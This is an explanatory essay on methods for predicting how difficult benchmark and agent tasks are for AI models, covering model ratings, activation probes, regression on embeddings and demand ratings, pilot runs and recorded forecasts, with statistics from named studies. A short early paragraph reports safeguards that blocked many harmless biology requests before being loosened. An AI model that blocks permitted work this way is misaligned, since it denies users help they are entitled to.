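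The evaluator also has to show that the model can't do the test task. A model that succeeds 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Ten failures therefore don't show that a determined attacker would also fail in a hundred attempts.

A cautious margin is enough when models given generous budgets and many attempts are still far below the dangerous level on many different kinds of test. Cybersecurity was probably like this in early 2024. According to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks then, so it hardly mattered whether experts had ranked the expert-level tasks correctly.

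Such margins don't last. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a 70-fold margin would disappear in about two and a half years. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the trend. A margin also doesn't help once a model passes every test, because evaluators have no failures left to reason from.

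Safeguards built on the assumption that a model is dangerous also block harmless work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The company continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for both medicine and weapons.

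## Ways to predict model difficulty better than by judgment alone

When a safety evaluator has no wide margin, the conclusion may depend on an expert's impression of how hard a task is. Researchers have looked for better predictors, which range in cost from asking a language model one question to running trials with expensive agents. Most of these methods are based on earlier results, so they work best on tasks that resemble earlier ones.

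### Asking a language model

The cheapest method is to show a language model an item and ask how hard it is. Li and colleagues tested this on medical, reading and SAT questions with known difficulty for students. Each of 21 models saw a question with its correct answer and rated how hard students would find it. GPT-4.1's ratings matched the students' results best, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. GPT-5, a stronger model, reached only 0.34. The average correlation across all the models was 0.41 for SAT mathematics and 0.13 for the medical questions.

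The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results. As with Angoff panels, this agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, and it limits how much averaging can help. On SAT mathematics, averaging the ratings of the 14 best models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, but adding weaker models then lowered it. On the medical questions, adding weaker models lowered the correlation from the start.

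Advanced models also tended to rate questions as easier than they were. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, GPT-5.4 did this with college admission questions and was very bad at recognising the hard ones. GPT-4.1 was again the best of the language models, with an agreement score of 0.578, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on about 1,000 questions of known difficulty, scored 0.625. With only 217 test questions, the gap could be due to chance. Telling a model to act as a weak student didn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues found that this usually changed the model's own accuracy by less than one percentage point.

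A designer who replaces an expert with a language model may still lose little accuracy, because experts' ratings are often poor too. Language models predicted difficulty somewhat better than the medical faculty in Kassab and colleagues' study and the professors at Groningen. But all of these ratings concern how hard questions are for people, not for AI models.

Li and colleagues also checked whether a model's ratings predicted its own mistakes. They used AUC, which here is the probability that a question the model got wrong had a higher difficulty rating than one it got right. The average was 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and GPT-5 did best with 0.67. Li and colleagues conclude that models lack insight into their own limits, but the test doesn't quite show that, because the prompt asked about difficulty for students. Even perfect ratings would predict the model's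 mistakes badly where students and models fail different questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* cites earlier work in which models could estimate their own chance of being right when researchers asked for it directly.

### Reading difficulty from inside a model

A model may contain information about difficulty that doesn't show up in its answers. As it processes a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers choose the weights to match the known difficulties of some questions, then use them to predict the difficulty of new ones. This method takes little compute because the model doesn't have to answer anything, but it requires access to the activations, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

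Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models, using 500 problems from each of several sets. On AMC competition problems, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty for human entrants. On GSM8K problems, whose difficulty scores came from language models' results, the best probe reached 0.58. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that a probe could sort DeepMath problems by labelled difficulty, although a language model may have assigned those labels.

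Because AMC and GSM8K problems differ in more than the source of their difficulty scores, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used the same AMC problems to predict both human difficulty and each model's success rate. The table gives rank correlations for two models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The "words only" rows come from a simple statistical model that used only the words in each problem, not activations.

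| Prediction | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words only | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's own success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Model's own success rate, words only | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

Vocabulary alone predicts much of the human difficulty, probably because contests for older pupils cover topics with their own terms, such as logarithms. The probe's high correlation is therefore less impressive than it looks, though the probe still predicts clearly better than vocabulary alone.

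These results are compatible with the poor ratings that Li and colleagues collected. A probe learns from hundreds of problems with known difficulties, while a model that is only asked to rate a question has no such examples. The model's activations can contain information about difficulty that doesn't affect the rating it writes. The studies also used different questions, and models' ratings were much better for mathematics than for medicine. Information about what people find hard is also different from information about the model's own failures, which the probes predicted much less accurately from the same activations.

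Probes that predict a model's own success are the more useful kind for a benchmark designer. On mathematics problems, they predicted whether a model would succeed with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.85, depending on the model and how it produced its answers. They also predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures on AMC problems better than the problems' true difficulty for humans did.

### Learning from many models' results

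A probe's prediction of success applies to one model. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) predicted difficulty for models in general, using the results of 172 models on 22 sets of questions. They used Llama 3 8B to convert each question into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that describes the text. They then fitted a linear formula that turns an embedding into a difficulty on the Rasch scale. A designer can use this formula to estimate the difficulty of a new question from its text alone.

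Across the 22 sets, the predicted difficulties accounted for models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated from the answers themselves. Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. Its questions came very close to the requested difficulty, but the team measured this with their own predictor, so the result doesn't show how hard models would find the questions.

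One hypothesis, proposed but left for others to test, is that a question is hard for a model when the model's training data contained little similar text. If this is right, how often people have written about similar questions will predict difficulty better than a designer's sense of how demanding the question is.

### Rating what an item demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaced the embedding, which doesn't show why an item should be hard, with ratings that people can understand. A language model rates each item on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of fields such as social science, and features such as how unusual the item is. One scale, volume, measures difficulty that comes from quantity. For example, ten easy sums marked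 as a single question rate high on volume but need little mathematical ability. A further rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

The researchers rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks and ran 15 models on them. For each model, they trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to predict that model's success from the ratings. They compared this with random forests that used embeddings and with a version of Llama they trained on the questions' text. The table shows average AUCs, weighted toward the more accurate models.

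| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Each predictor covers a single model, so it can't gain from knowing which models are strong. Predicting the same chance for every item scores exactly 0.5. The embeddings were useless on new benchmarks, while the demand ratings kept most of their accuracy. The ratings probably transferred better because a rating for logical reasoning means the same thing on any benchmark, whereas a pattern in an embedding may only show which benchmark an item came from.

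Predictions based on the demand ratings also roughly matched the actual level of difficulty. When items from new benchmarks were grouped by predicted chance of success, the predicted and actual success rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average. This figure could understate the errors on individual benchmarks, because they could partly cancel out.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* presents the ratings as a way to link a model's failures to particular demands. If an item requires level 4 social science knowledge and a model's ability is only level 2, the designer can predict that the model will fail and explain why. But each new model must first attempt a large set of rated items. The method also did worse on models built for extended reasoning. On new benchmarks, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1 but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the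 set has too few extremely hard items. The best models at the time solved a fair share of items at level 5, so the scales will need higher levels to describe what newer models find hard.

### Agent Psychometrics

The problem text of an agent task may leave out much of what makes the task hard. A request to fix a bug can be two sentences long, while the difficulty lies in the code or in what the tests check. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) adapted the earlier method to such tasks by also using the reference solution, the tests and the code repository.

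They started with published results on four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which asks agents to make software run nearly as fast as an expert's version. They estimated each task's difficulty with the Rasch formula and described the task in two ways, as an embedding of the problem and its solution and as a set of 15 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 provided 12 of the ratings, such as how complex the solution is and whether the description hints at it. GPT-5.4 explored the code repository and provided the other three, including how widely the necessary changes are spread.

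Ridge regression then turned these numbers into a predicted difficulty. Like ordinary regression, it gives each number a weight, multiplies and adds up. It chooses the weights that minimise

sum of (fitted difficulty − predicted difficulty)² + λ × (sum of squared weights).

The last term penalizes large weights. Without it, a formula that uses thousands of embedding numbers and is fitted to only a few hundred tasks could match the known difficulties of those tasks perfectly and still fail to predict the difficulty of new ones. The researchers chose λ by testing different values on tasks held back from the fit.

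Suppose the regression found this formula, with invented weights:

difficulty = 0.5 × solution complexity + 0.3 × debugging complexity − 0.4 × solution hints − 2.

A task with ratings of 4, 3 and 1 has a predicted difficulty of 0.5. By the Rasch formula, an agent of ability 1.5 has a 73% chance of solving it. If the description contained the whole solution, the hint rating would be 3, the difficulty would fall to −0.3, and the agent's chance would rise to 86%.

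Ge and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The naive baseline ignores differences between tasks and uses only an agent's or model's average success rate. The upper bound comes from fitting the Rasch formula to all the results, including those being predicted.

| What was new | Naive baseline | Predictor | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
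| Tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks in GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| All of SWE-Bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

(The first four rows use the ratings and the embedding together. The last two use the ratings alone, which did slightly better on new benchmarks.)

On new tasks, the predictor closed between 30% and 54% of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound. On new benchmarks, it closed a little over a third, and Ge and colleagues call its predictions there a coarse first estimate. The result for new benchmarks may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the 15 ratings for being useful across all four benchmarks, including the two they later treated as new.

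The extra material helped, but the most useful source varied by benchmark. An embedding of the problem statement alone, as in Truong and colleagues' method, gave an AUC of 0.695 on new GSO tasks, no better than the baseline. When the researchers added sources to the ratings one at a time, the tests raised the AUC on SWE-bench Verified from 0.797 to 0.833, and the reference solution raised it on GSO from 0.728 to 0.774. On Terminal-Bench, nothing beyond the problem statement made much difference.

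The reference solution improved these predictions, even though people tend to judge difficulty less well once they know the answer. The regression probably avoids this problem because its weights come from agents' actual results, whereas people can mistake a familiar step for an easy one.

AUC measures only how well the predictions are ordered. A designer could use the method to sort a new benchmark's tasks by difficulty, but would need other evidence to predict the average score.

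Ge and colleagues compared their method with an uninformed baseline, not with human designers, so they didn't show that it beats expert judgment. On Terminal-Bench, the rating model was even given the task author's label of easy, medium or hard. Some of the ratings may also predict difficulty largely because they reflect how long a task takes, since similar ratings explained almost nothing beyond length on METR's tasks.

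### Pilot runs

Running agents on some of the tasks, as Bercovich advises, costs more but requires less guesswork. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 for an average run of SWE-bench Verified, or about $0.70 to $1 for each of its 500 tasks. Longer tasks, such as those in MirrorCode, can cost far more.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of a model's overall success rate. If a designer runs a model once on each of 20 tasks chosen at random from a set of 200, and it solves 10, its success rate on the full set is probably between 30% and 70%. With 40 successes on 80 tasks, the range narrows to about 41% to 59%. A few attempts at a single task give an even rougher estimate of the model's success rate on that task.

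Designers can therefore combine pilot runs with statistical predictors. The predictor ranks all 200 tasks, and the designer shifts the predicted difficulties up or down until their average matches the pilot's. Choosing the pilot tasks at random matters because a pilot of only the tasks that seem hardest is a poor guide to the average across all 200.

The results in *Agent Psychometrics* suggest that pilot data help more with predicting the overall level of difficulty than with predicting which tasks are harder than others. On SWE-Bench Pro, the predictor's AUC was 0.696 without any results from that benchmark and 0.763 with them. A naive baseline with no information about which tasks are hard rose by more, from 0.571 to 0.656, so most of the predictor's gain probably came from knowing how strong each agent was on that benchmark. The two experiments used somewhat different sets of agents,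 so the comparison isn't exact.

Adaptive testing can reduce the number of tasks needed in a pilot run when a benchmark already has results from other agents. After each attempt, it updates its estimate of the new agent's ability and picks the task where the agent's chance of success is closest to 50%, because that attempt will be the most informative. Ge and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Verified with 30 new combinations of familiar models and software. Their first estimate, based only on the model and software, was about as accurate as testing an agent on ten random tasks. By about 40 tasks, random and adaptive testing gave similar results.

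### Putting forecasts on record

None of these methods shows how good a particular designer's judgment is. To test it, researchers need the designer to write down a forecast for each item before any model attempts it. This takes little time, and it would let them score the designer and a statistical predictor on the same items, which Ge and colleagues did not do.

A useful forecast specifies the model, the number of attempts, the budget and the surrounding software, since each can change the result. It should be a probability rather than a label such as "hard", so that its error can be measured. The designer should also keep the forecasts for items that later get dropped, because otherwise the tasks that turned out to be surprisingly easy will be missing from the record.

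Predictions should be scored separately on how well they rank items by difficulty and how closely they match the actual level of difficulty. Judging the ranking takes a fair number of items. A rank correlation of 0.4 on 10 items is weak evidence of skill, because a designer guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in eight. On 40 items, this would happen less than one time in a hundred.

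For an overall score, the Brier score may suit designers better than the log loss Carlini used. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Forecasting 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. The worst possible score on an item is 1, so one overconfident forecast can't dominate the average the way it can with log loss.

Designers could also learn from such a record, but probably more about how hard tasks are overall than about how they rank in difficulty, since feedback didn't make Bejar's test developers accurate.

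### When the next models arrive

All of these methods rely on results from existing models, but designers usually want to know how later models will perform. This would be a minor problem if newer models were stronger in every respect, because tasks would keep the same order of difficulty and designers would only need to update their estimates of the models' ability.

Truong and colleagues found some support for predicting a model's ability in advance. They predicted the abilities of 67 models from the computing power used to train them, and reached an AUC of 0.82 on held-out models and questions. But many developers don't publish the amount of computing power they used, which the method requires. Ge and colleagues' method can't make predictions for an agent whose model or software is missing from their data.

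The order of difficulty can change too. Suppose past agents often failed when a repair involved many files, so the regression gave that property a large weight. If developers then train models on such repairs, the predictor will keep rating these tasks as hard after they have become easy.

Some results suggest that a model's failures become harder to predict as it improves. When GPT-OSS-20B used more reasoning effort, its success rate on mathematics problems rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76, so some of the information was still there but the linear probe did not capture it. Lugoloobi and Russell also found that as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved during training on mathematics problems, probes for difficulty based on language models' results became less accurate, while probes for human difficulty became more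 accurate.

Human difficulty thus seems to be a more stable target for prediction than model difficulty, but it is less relevant to which tasks a model will fail. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort increased, the rank correlation between human difficulty and the probe's predictions of the model's own difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.

*Agent Psychometrics* doesn't test how quickly predictions go out of date, because the agents whose results Ge and colleagues predicted, or at least their models and software, also appeared in the data used to fit the predictor. A stricter test would fit the predictor only to agents released before a certain date, then score it on later agents attempting new tasks. Public results on SWE-bench Verified cover more than a hundred agents, so researchers could do a first version of this test without any new runs.
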